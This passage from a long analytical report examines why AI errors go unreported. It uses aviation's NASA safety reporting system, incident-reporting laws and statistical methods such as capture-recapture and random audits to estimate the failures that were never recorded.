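2. Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days. They are mostly retired controllers and mechanics or current and former pilots, and they may not hold jobs with the FAA or an airline.
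3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up anything the report leaves unclear.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts remove everything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. Analysts also choose reports for a public database and a monthly newsletter.

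Accidents and crimes get no such protection. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

For everything else, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the FAA will not seek the reports from NASA or use them to punish anyone. The FAA may still learn of the altitude violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It will then waive any fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have shown that the pilot was unqualified, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

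### Shame, liability and futility

Removing the pilot's identity is the main protection against shame. A pilot can describe a foolish mistake without a manager or colleague learning who made it, and the only person likely to ask about it is an analyst who knows the work. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

The ban on using reports for enforcement and the waiver of penalties deal with liability. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an older NASA paper, argues that fear of the consequences often stops surviving crew members from admitting an error after an accident, and that reports of lesser incidents avoid this problem. Legal protection may matter to other professions too. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits. But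 the physicians were predicting their own behavior, and some might still have stayed silent. The FAA's waiver also offers less protection than the survey described, because it covers only the FAA's own penalties and does not bind employers or courts.

Alerts and the newsletter counter the sense that reporting is futile, because they show people that somebody reads the reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. But NASA cannot order anybody to fix a problem. In NASA ASRS (2013) figures on how recipients responded to alerts, 27% had acted because of the alert, 11% had started to, 19% disputed the facts, and 10% said the alert contained too little information to act on. Confidentiality may partly explain the disputes and the missing information, because a recipient cannot question an anonymous pilot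 or look up a flight whose details NASA has removed.

### Why two million reports do not give an error rate

ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) gives a monthly average of 11,000 reports for 2025, but NASA received 8,846 in February 2026 and, according to NASA ASRS's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), 9,881 in April.

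The FAA warns that the reports should not generally be used to work out trends or how common different problems are. Some people do not know about the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and people may not think an event is serious enough to report. NASA also does not investigate most reports, so the accounts may be inaccurate. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements.

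The system's report totals can be misleading as a measure of danger. It received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, but that doesn't mean flying became 22 times as dangerous. Between 2019 and 2020, reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so we can't infer much from the drop about whether the remaining flights were safer.

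The offer of a waiver also biases which events get reported. Pilots have most to gain from reporting an event that might get them punished, and the FAA acknowledges that some report to reduce their culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. Rule violations may therefore be over-represented compared with problems such as badly designed switches. In April 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent in 4,965 reports and mechanics sent in 281. Mechanics may have fewer incidents to report, or they may be less likely to report them.

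Smaller programmes have the same difficulty. When reports to a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined during 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part. NASA also surveyed pilots directly to try to measure how often problems occur. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed that project and recommended against using its public data to estimate rates or trends.

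ASRS can reveal that a problem exists, as a single good report of the misunderstood clearance might have done before the TWA crash. An AI reporting system could do the same. A hundred reports of one drafting tool inventing the same kind of citation would justify a warning, even if nobody knew how many lawyers had used the tool.

### An invented citation caught before filing

Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. People should also find them easier to admit, since there is no victim who might sue them or whom they would have to face.

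A junior lawyer might ask a chatbot for supporting cases, paste five into a brief and discover the evening before filing that one does not exist. If the lawyer deletes it, no court or journalist will see the citation, so only the lawyer can report the error.

The lawyer could report the error to the firm, the chatbot's maker or the body that licenses lawyers. Each might use the information, but each has a reason to hold it against the lawyer or to play it down. An equivalent of NASA would be a body that understands legal work but has no power over the people who do it, perhaps a university or a non-profit. It would need to know which tool the lawyer used, what the lawyer asked and how the error came to light. It would have to remove the client's details as well as the lawyer's, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality.

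The lawyer's gain from reporting is less clear. A pilot's report protects the pilot from a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation from somebody else. If a penalty would cost the pilot $5,000 and there is a 30% chance that the FAA finds out, a report that removes the penalty is worth $1,500 on average. The lawyer has broken no court rule, and nobody else is likely to find out, so a waiver from the court would be worth almost nothing. If the firm forbids chatbots, the lawyer mainly fears how the firm will respond, and an outside body cannot promise that the firm will be lenient.

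An employer could make that promise itself, for example by agreeing not to discipline anyone who reports an AI error within 10 days, even if they had used an unauthorised tool. The consultant who sent a client an invented growth rate would gain more from this than the junior lawyer, because the client might still ask about the corrected file. Feedback, such as a message that 30 other lawyers had found the same fault and the vendor had fixed it, might also persuade some people to report.

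The channel would also need a threshold for what to report. People who use chatbots for work correct small errors all the time, and analysts could not read a report of every one. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can flood a system with reports of little use, while a vague one lets companies avoid reporting. One workable rule might be to ask only for errors that had already passed somebody's check. The junior lawyer's case would count if the lawyer had read and approved the brief before spotting the false citation.

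### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions. The last column of the table applies their framework to near misses in legal work.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | Lawyers' AI near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or governments | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Lawyers and their staff, to a body that cannot discipline them |
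| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident | Near miss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Warnings to firms and vendors |

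Wei and Heim conclude that the right level of anonymity depends on who is reporting and whether they expect retaliation. Hiding a person's identity can reduce their fear of reprisals and a damaged reputation. Organisations required by law to report mostly do so openly or confidentially. In a confidential system, analysts know who the reporter is but do not tell others, so they can call back with questions. Full anonymity offers more protection but prevents these follow-up questions, which would be a serious loss when the cause of an AI error depends on exactly what the user typed.

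The framework draws on nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Several rely on more than one reporting channel, because no single group sees every failure. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories all contribute information about pesticide harm. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. AI errors are probably at least as scattered, since a hospital, a law firm and a school can all use the same model without having any contact with one another.

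The reporting of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife is encouraging. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions reach the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other sources add to the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports. It probably helps that a bird strike is rarely anyone's fault and often leaves a visible mark. Someone who deletes an invented, AI-generated citation leaves no trace of the error and may feel at fault for it.

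NASA runs a system similar to ASRS for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes, and AI can cause harm in almost any line of work. Most of these objections concern developers, whose cooperation would matter less to a reporting channel for people who use AI at work.

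### Channels for AI errors in healthcare

Hospitals already have something close to an independent channel. ECRI, the patient safety non-profit that surveyed healthcare staff about AI errors, has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a pathway for suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If the problem threatens patients elsewhere, ECRI warns manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

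Every reporter gets an answer, so this channel should do more than most to counter the belief that reporting is futile. Confidentiality should make shame less of a deterrent. But ECRI cannot waive penalties, so a nurse who used a forbidden chatbot has less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA. The announcement gives no figures on AI reports received. Even a large number would not show how often AI errs, for the same reasons as in aviation.

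The US government also gives clinicians a modest incentive to record AI errors within their own organisations. Medicare adjusts some clinicians' payments according to a score, and they can earn credit towards it through approved improvement activities. One activity, described in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, requires clinicians to add an AI field to a patient safety reporting system and to have procedures for identifying harm linked to AI, finding its cause and preventing a repeat.

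A field on the form would remind staff to consider whether AI played a part. But a clinic earns the credit for creating the field and the procedures, and could do so even if nobody filed a report. The description of the activity includes near misses, but according to the list of required evidence, procedures should only "ideally" cover them. The definition of AI covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so a hospital that follows it could count errors by a simple dose calculator as AI events. Its total would not be comparable with that of a hospital that counts only errors by machine learning tools.

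### Who has to report by law

Laws that require reporting apply even to people who would rather not admit a failure, but so far they cover a small part of AI use. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main laws as narrow and fragmented.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Has applied since August 2025 |
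| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and in some cases organisations that use them | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Due to apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
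| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California | Applies from 2027 |

Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI. Wei and Heim, writing earlier, also list China and South Korea. China's rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems, but this is different from reporting errors. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an incident report.

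Outsiders may learn little even from the reports that companies do file. Reports under the two EU duties go to different authorities, which do not have to combine or publish them. The American laws do not require public disclosure of the incidents either. California's law lets members of the public report incidents, but only the same severe kinds that developers must report.

None of these laws would cover the consultant's growth rate, the junior lawyer's citation or the bad financial advice that an embarrassed user never mentions. Lowering the reporting threshold would lead companies to report more of the failures they already know about, but it would reveal few of the failures that users keep to themselves.

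### Does immunity protect careless people?

Critics of immunity can fairly object that it lets people escape the consequences of negligence. A lawyer who never checks citations could report each false one and carry on, while clients bear the risk. Pilots, too, could file reports to avoid punishment and learn nothing from them.

The FAA responds by limiting the immunity. Reporting an accident earns no waiver, so a person whose carelessness hurts someone cannot use the form to escape a penalty. A pilot with a recent violation on record gets no waiver either, which stops anyone from relying on it repeatedly. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, even when it imposes no penalty.

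The requirement that a violation be inadvertent can rule out a waiver even when the violation was not deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, an article from a law firm, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals from pilots, upheld a refusal to waive a penalty. The board agreed that the pilot's conduct, though not deliberate, had not been inadvertent either. The law firm regards the decision as a blow to the programme, which is a reasonable view because a pilot who cannot predict whether the waiver will apply has less reason to report.

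A similar line would be hard to draw for AI. A lawyer who checks 20 citations and overlooks one has made an inadvertent mistake, while one who decides to check none has taken a deliberate risk, even without intending to mislead the court. Many mistakes would fall between these two, such as that of a lawyer who checked that each cited case existed but did not read it. The simplest place to begin would be with errors that somebody caught before they did harm. Wei and Heim report a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. Protecting them would not deprive anyone of compensation, because nobody would have been harmed.

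That limit would be less clear than in aviation, where an accident is usually obvious. Someone might report a chatbot's bad medical advice as a near miss and fall ill because of it a month later. A fair rule would withdraw the immunity if harm emerged, but then anyone who reported early would risk losing it.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Mandatory reporting has worked where somebody could check compliance. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Under these laws, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Mandates also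 generate most of the reports in some systems. According to one analysis, about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers that are required to submit them.

But companies can technically comply with a mandate and still reveal little. Carmakers responded to unclear rules by denying that defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for defects it had denied. Hospitals failed to report most of the events that US rules required them to report, even when the facts were in the patient's file.

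Voluntary reporting can reach smaller failures and people whom no law covers, but it produces uneven data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents out and made the remaining data hard to compare. It recommends that an independent body collect mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports and reports from the public, all in a standard format. It also proposes an agency to investigate significant incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

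This combination makes sense because the two methods suit different failures. A death or a large data breach leaves evidence, so a regulator has some chance of discovering that a company failed to report it. A law requiring lawyers to report every invented citation they deleted would be almost impossible to enforce, and some lawyers might stop checking for them. A voluntary system with real protection for people who report is the better choice for near misses, though it will collect only errors that people have noticed.

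The protection would still depend heavily on employers. A lawyer or consultant could report to an outside body without asking their firm, and the body could keep their name secret. But in a small firm a colleague might recognise the case from its details, and only the firm could promise not to punish whoever reported it. Employers that discipline staff for breaking a ban on AI would perhaps be the least interested in making that promise, even though their staff would be hiding the largest number of errors.

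## Can the missing failures be estimated?

Even a good reporting system misses some failures, so anyone who wants a total has to estimate the rest. An analyst can scale up the count, compare overlapping lists, look only at changes over time, work out how uneven reporting would have to be to overturn a ranking, or check a random sample directly. Each method relies on an assumption that can be false when people hide failures out of shame.

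### Multiplying the count

The simplest correction divides the number of records by the reporting probability:

true number = records / reporting probability

If an employer's log holds 200 AI errors, the true total is 2,000 if staff report 10% of errors and 10,000 if they report only 2%. The estimate is only as accurate as the reporting rate used, which somebody has to measure separately.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses this method to estimate losses to fraud. Fraud is a useful comparison because its victims, like people misled by a chatbot, often have to admit that they trusted something they should have doubted. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The estimated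 losses are therefore about 4 to 40 times the reported losses. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's caution that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". The figures cover all kinds of fraud, and Novak notes that the FTC has no separate data on scams that use AI.

The previous report, FTC (2025), shows how the agency made the equivalent estimate for 2024. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and cover victims of all ages.

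| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 0.154 | 7.7 (2.0% reported) | 7.7 (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.791 | 11.8 (6.7% reported) | 11.8 (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | 11.8 | 176 (6.7% reported) | 11.8 (100% reported) |
| Total | about 12.8 | 195.9 | 31.3 |

The two estimates differ only in the reporting rate they assume for the largest losses, which make up 93% of the money reported. The FTC has no measured rate for these losses, so it assumes 6.7% in one estimate and 100% in the other. The 100% rate is almost certainly too high, and the FTC calls the resulting estimate very conservative.

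The 2.0% and 6.7% come from the FTC economist Raval. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018) compared the number of victims with the number of complaints for nine companies that the authorities had pursued for fraud. The victim counts came from the companies' customer records, which include victims who told nobody. Complaints ranged from 0.35 to 143.8 per 1,000 victims. The average loss was below $10,000 in all nine cases.

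Simple averages of Raval's cases reproduce both of the FTC's rates, but the lower one depends heavily on a single case. Six cases had average losses under $1,000. One of them, which involved money transfers to impostors, had 109.4 complaints per 1,000 victims, while the other five had between 0.35 and 7.3. Without the money-transfer case, the average would fall from 2.0% to about 0.26%, and the estimate for small losses would rise from $7.7 billion to about $60 billion.

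The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* instead uses a single multiplier for all victims. It multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1, which implies that victims report about 14% of losses, and estimates total losses of $148.2 billion for 2025. A single figure is easier to quote than the FTC's range, but it doesn't show how little anyone knows about the largest losses.

A single multiplier also hides differences between groups. Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents in a postal area rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. He calculated that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from the median area. FTC workshops had suggested embarrassment as one explanation for low reporting in these communities, but Raval thinks lower social trust fits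 the evidence better.

The main obstacle for AI failures is that hardly anyone has measured a reporting probability. Companies could measure one when they discover a fault that affected an identifiable group of users. If a chatbot gave 5,000 people the same wrong tax deadline and 10 of them complained, the reporting probability for that error would be 0.2%. But it would be wrong to apply that rate to bad advice about a sexual problem or a gambling debt. The multiplier is valid only if people report the unmeasured failures as readily as the measured ones, and shame makes them less willing to report. A rate is also hardest to obtain for the failures people find most embarrassing.

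### Comparing two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of failures from the overlap between two lists of them, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of how likely failures are to be reported. Biologists developed the method to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turned up in a second catch.

Suppose a company's error log contains 200 AI failures, an outside reporting channel contains 150, and 30 failures appear in both. The log includes 30 of the channel's 150 cases, or 20%. If the channel's cases are typical, the log also holds about 20% of all failures, which makes the total about 1,000. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which used the method to count infections, applies a version by the statistician Chapman that reduces the bias in small samples:

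*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared cases. In the example, the estimated total is 201 × 151/31 − 1, or about 978 failures. The two lists contain 320 different failures between them, so about 658 are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 700 to 1,256, but it allows only for chance.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a failure any more or less likely to be on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, gives an example of how this assumption can fail. When the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death, the doctor who signs the death certificate probably hears of it too, so the same deaths reach several registers. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.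 The study also cites a warning that nobody can test the assumption directly.

This problem is especially severe for AI incident databases because they rely on the same news coverage. Suppose 5,000 failures occurred and journalists covered 500 of them. If one database picks up 200 of those 500 at random and another picks up 150, they will share about 60 cases, and the formula will give a total of about 497. That is close to the number of failures that made the news, but it leaves out the other 4,500. In practice, both databases are likely to include the most famous stories, which increases the overlap. With 100 shared cases, the estimate would be about 300, fewer than the number journalists covered.

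Adding more lists can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health data, strongly recommends using at least three sources, because a third makes it possible to assess whether the other two depend on each other. Only one study in the review had used three. But extra lists and better models do not help if one list was copied from another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes an aviation accident dataset, reports that a planned capture–recapture estimate of the events missed by all its sources was abandoned because the dataset had already absorbed the two lists it was to be compared with. An AI database that imports cases from other AI databases would have the same problem.

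Lists can also overlap too little. Someone who has confessed an error to an outside channel may feel no need to tell their employer, or may have gone outside to avoid telling them. If only 10 failures appeared in both lists instead of 30, the estimate would rise from 978 to about 2,758. Anonymity has a similar effect, because an analyst cannot match two accounts of the same event without names and dates. If the analyst recognised only 20 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate would be about 1,444.

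Shame biases these estimates most when people tell nobody about a failure. Such failures cannot appear on any voluntary list, so the overlap between lists contains no information about them. Automatic logs avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture–recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, using synthetic data. Two such logs can still miss the same actions if a technical fault makes both fail at once.

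### Do stable biases cancel out?

An analyst who cannot estimate the total may still be able to tell whether it is rising. For two periods,

*R*₂/*R*₁ = (*H*₂/*H*₁) × (*p*₂/*p*₁)

where *R* is the number of records, *H* the number of harmful failures and *p* the reporting probability. If *p* is the same in both periods, the last ratio is 1 and the records rise in step with the harm, even if *p* is tiny and nobody knows what it is. This is what Mengesha and colleagues mean when they argue that stable biases cancel out, provided that the method of measurement also stays fixed.

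The argument is sound, but *p* is unlikely to be stable for AI. As using AI becomes normal, people may grow less ashamed of its mistakes. If disclosure rises from 10% to 20% while records rise by half, the number of failures has fallen by a quarter. Growing media interest has the same effect at a later stage, by raising the share of failures that get reported. AI Incident Database reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or 2.25-fold in total. If the share of failures that journalists and editors picked up grew 1.5-fold over the same period, the failures themselves rose only 1.5-fold.

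Changing a reporting form can create a trend in the number of reports. The FTC redesigned its fraud complaint site in 2020 to make reporting easier and to show people that their reports were useful. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) found that the redesign raised completed online complaints by 28%, mainly because more of the people who started a complaint finished it. Older people's reports of losing money to fraud rose by 59% between 2020 and 2024. If the redesign had raised all of those reports by 28%, the underlying increase would have been about 24%. That is an extreme assumption, since many reports reach the FTC in other ways, but the redesign could plausibly explain part of the rise.

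One prolific contributor can also affect how many incidents a database records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures and attacks involving AI agents, gets its largest block of entries from a single research site. If that site hired more staff, the registry would grow whether or not agents had become more dangerous. The registry states that none of its counts estimates how common failures are.

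As with user complaints, trends are also misleading if developers fix the obvious errors first. The count can even fall while failures rise. Suppose people report 10% of obvious errors and 1% of subtle ones. In the first year there are 1,000 of each, which produce 110 records. Developers then fix half the obvious errors, but wider use raises the number of subtle ones to 5,000. In the second year, records fall 9% to 100, although failures have risen from 2,000 to 5,500.

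Mengesha and colleagues reduce this problem by asking narrow questions about one kind of harm. They also allow for error in each year's figures separately, so their model does not assume that the errors cancel out. For self-harm, the model gave a weight of 58.6% to the conclusion that conversations were becoming safer as use grew, 9.8% to the conclusion that they were becoming more dangerous, and 31.6% to no conclusion. These weights depend on the researchers' rough judgements of how wrong each estimate could be.

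### How insurers adjust for use

Insurers care less about the number of failures than about the risk each customer brings, so they need to allow for growth in use. Splitting harm into harm per use and the amount of use gives

change in records = change in harm per use × change in use × change in reporting probability

If records triple while use quadruples and reporting probability rises by half, harm per use has halved, since 3/(4 × 1.5) is 0.5.

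*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts part of this adjustment by building an index of incidents and an index of usage, then plotting the ratio of incidents to usage. It tests the result by leaving out one or two components of the indices at a time. This can show whether a single odd source is responsible for the trend, but it cannot reveal a bias that all the sources share. If every news outlet loses interest in routine AI mistakes at once, the ratio will fall whichever component the analyst removes, and AI will look safer than it is.

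The same paper recommends that insurers pool their policyholders' private data with public reports in a shared incident database. Claims could reveal some failures that people would otherwise hide out of shame, because claimants have to say what went wrong to be paid. Losses too small to be worth claiming would still be missing. AI's role may also go unrecorded, since most insurance that covers AI agents today is in older cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. The paper suggests requiring a structured technical report before an insurer settles a major claim, which would help establish AI's role in the largest cases.

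### How uneven would reporting have to be?

Sometimes the question is which of two harms is more common. Suppose a database has 300 records of harm A, such as chatbots embarrassing companies in public, and 60 records of harm B, such as people losing money on a chatbot's financial advice. The true numbers are 300/*p*_A and 60/*p*_B. B is really the more common harm if

*p*_A/*p*_B > 300/60 = 5

If a database contains 300 cases of A and 60 of B, its ranking is wrong only if cases of A are more than five times as likely to be reported. For example, if people report 30% of A and 5% of B, there were actually 1,000 cases of A and 1,200 of B. An analyst doesn't need to know either reporting rate to check the ranking, only whether their ratio could be greater than five.

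Fraud data suggest that gaps of this size are realistic. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* reports that about 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to the government or the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints body, compared with under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. The first rate is more than 20 times the second. Embarrassment about weight may explain some of the difference, but buyers may also have lost too little to bother complaining, or blamed themselves when the product did not work. The effect on the ranking is the same whatever the cause. If reporting rates for AI harms differ as much, a database in which A outnumbers B by five to one is weak evidence that A is more common, while a hundredfold lead would be much harder to explain by differences in reporting.

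*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes two related tests for AI incident data. One calculates the full range of results that the missing cases would allow. In the example, B would equal A if there were 240 unreported failures and all of them were cases of B. Those 240 would be 40% of the new total of 600, so if more than 40% of failures are missing, either A or B could be more common. AI databases almost certainly miss far more than that for most harms, so the test will usually be inconclusive unless the analyst can rule out some of the extreme possibilities.

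The other test is the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden third factor would have to be to explain an association between two things. For an observed ratio *RR* it is

*RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1))

For a ratio of 5, the E-value is about 9.5. An analyst who used it to judge underreporting would be too confident in the ranking, because a fivefold difference in reporting rates is enough to produce the same ratio. The E-value is better suited to other problems, such as whether companies that automate more also do riskier work.

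Tipping-point analysis requires the weakest assumptions of the five methods, but someone still has to decide which ratios are plausible. People tend to judge this from the cases they know about, which under-represent the most shameful failures. Indirect questioning could provide better limits on the ratios, at least for failures that people have noticed.

### Checking a random sample

An audit does not wait for anybody to report. Reviewers draw a random sample of documents or conversations, look for failures and scale up the result, much as the hospital reviewers did with patients' records. They can correct for their own mistakes with the formula for misattributed failures, using shares instead of totals. If they flag a share *q* of the sample, the estimated share of failures in the whole collection is

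π = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the share of real failures that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of sound items that they wrongly flag.

Suppose a consulting firm produces 10,000 documents a year. Reviewers check 500 at random and flag 40, or 8%, as containing an AI error. If they catch 80% of the documents with such errors and wrongly flag 3% of the others, the true share is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 6.5%, which is 650 documents a year. Because of sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere from about 340 to 960. If the firm's error log for that year contains 20 such documents, staff reported about 3% of them. In later years, the firm can divide the number logged for similar work by that rate to estimate the total, as long as staff remain equally willing to report.

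A random sample also solves the main problem with comparing lists. If one of the two lists is a random sample, it includes hidden failures at the same rate as other failures, so its overlap with the other list gives a fair estimate of how much that list misses.

Auditors can examine finished work or the conversations that produced it:

- **Work products.** A reviewer who checks the sources in a report can find an invented figure that nobody noticed or admitted, including one from a chatbot the firm had banned. But the document may not show whether AI or a person made the mistake, and an error that somebody corrected before saving the file will have disappeared. The employer controls access and may not want a written list of faulty reports that a client's lawyers could demand.
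- **Conversation logs.** Logs include errors that the user later caught, but rarely show what harm followed. The chatbot's provider usually controls access, though a business customer may be able to see its own staff's conversations.

Conversations can be private, so companies may have software classify them and release only totals for large groups. OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning and Anthropic's on disempowerment come from audits of roughly this kind, and outsiders cannot easily check them. An independent auditor could draw the sample and set the definitions while the conversations stay on the company's computers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes partnerships with the organisations that use AI as the most direct way to get the data that public incident databases lack.

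Like false blame, reviewer error matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million conversations contain a particular harmful reply, and review software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 1,350 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so more than 40% of its flags will be wrong. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI has warned that small differences in measurement can considerably change its figures on self-harm, because such events are rare. Reviewers can also miss the same errors that users miss, which makes the estimate too low.

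Shame can bias an audit when people know that somebody is checking. In a hypothetical company, staff use the official chatbot 10,000 times a year, and 600 of those uses lead to errors. After the company announces that it will review the logs, staff move 2,000 of their riskiest tasks, which account for 300 of the errors, to chatbots on their own phones. The logs now show 300 errors in 8,000 uses, so the error rate appears to have fallen from 6% to 3.75%, although the true rate is unchanged. Much workplace chatbot use may already be missing from company logs, since many office workers use unauthorised tools.

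Removing names from the logs and promising not to punish anyone would give staff less reason to switch to unlogged tools. Checking finished documents as well would catch some errors from those tools. Reviewing logs in secret would avoid the problem for a while, but staff who found out would have good reason to hide more.

### Choosing a correction

The methods differ in which of the six filters they can repair, and in price.

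| Method | Cost | Filters it can repair | How shame breaks it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Low with a known rate, high if somebody must measure one | Whichever filters the measured rate covers | People report embarrassing failures less often than those used to measure the rate | Which failures are missing, and why |
| Two lists | Moderate, mostly for matching cases | Mainly capture, and some disclosure | Some people tell nobody | Failures with no chance of reaching either list |
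| Trends | Low | None, but a constant loss cancels out | Stigma grows or fades | The total |
| Tipping point | Very low | None | The real gap in reporting is larger than the analyst thinks plausible | Which harm is really more common, if the gap could be that large |
| Audit | High | Detection and disclosure, and attribution if logs are available | People move to tools that nobody checks | Use outside the sample, errors the reviewers miss, and often the harm that followed |

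The simpler methods are worth using first because they can show that a more laborious one is unnecessary. For example, if a ranking would stay the same under any plausible gap in reporting, it doesn't need an audit to support it. When the answer depends on failures that people hid or never noticed, the first four methods can do little without outside data, and an audit is the most direct way to get that data. Even a small audit could help. If reviewers found no serious errors in 500 randomly chosen documents, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below about 0.6%, provided they would have recognised such errors.

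Only an audit would be likely to find the consultant's invented growth rate. It wasn't on any list, so comparing lists would miss it, and a multiplier would count it in a total without identifying it. A reviewer would also need the earlier version and the chat log, because the corrected report would show nothing wrong.
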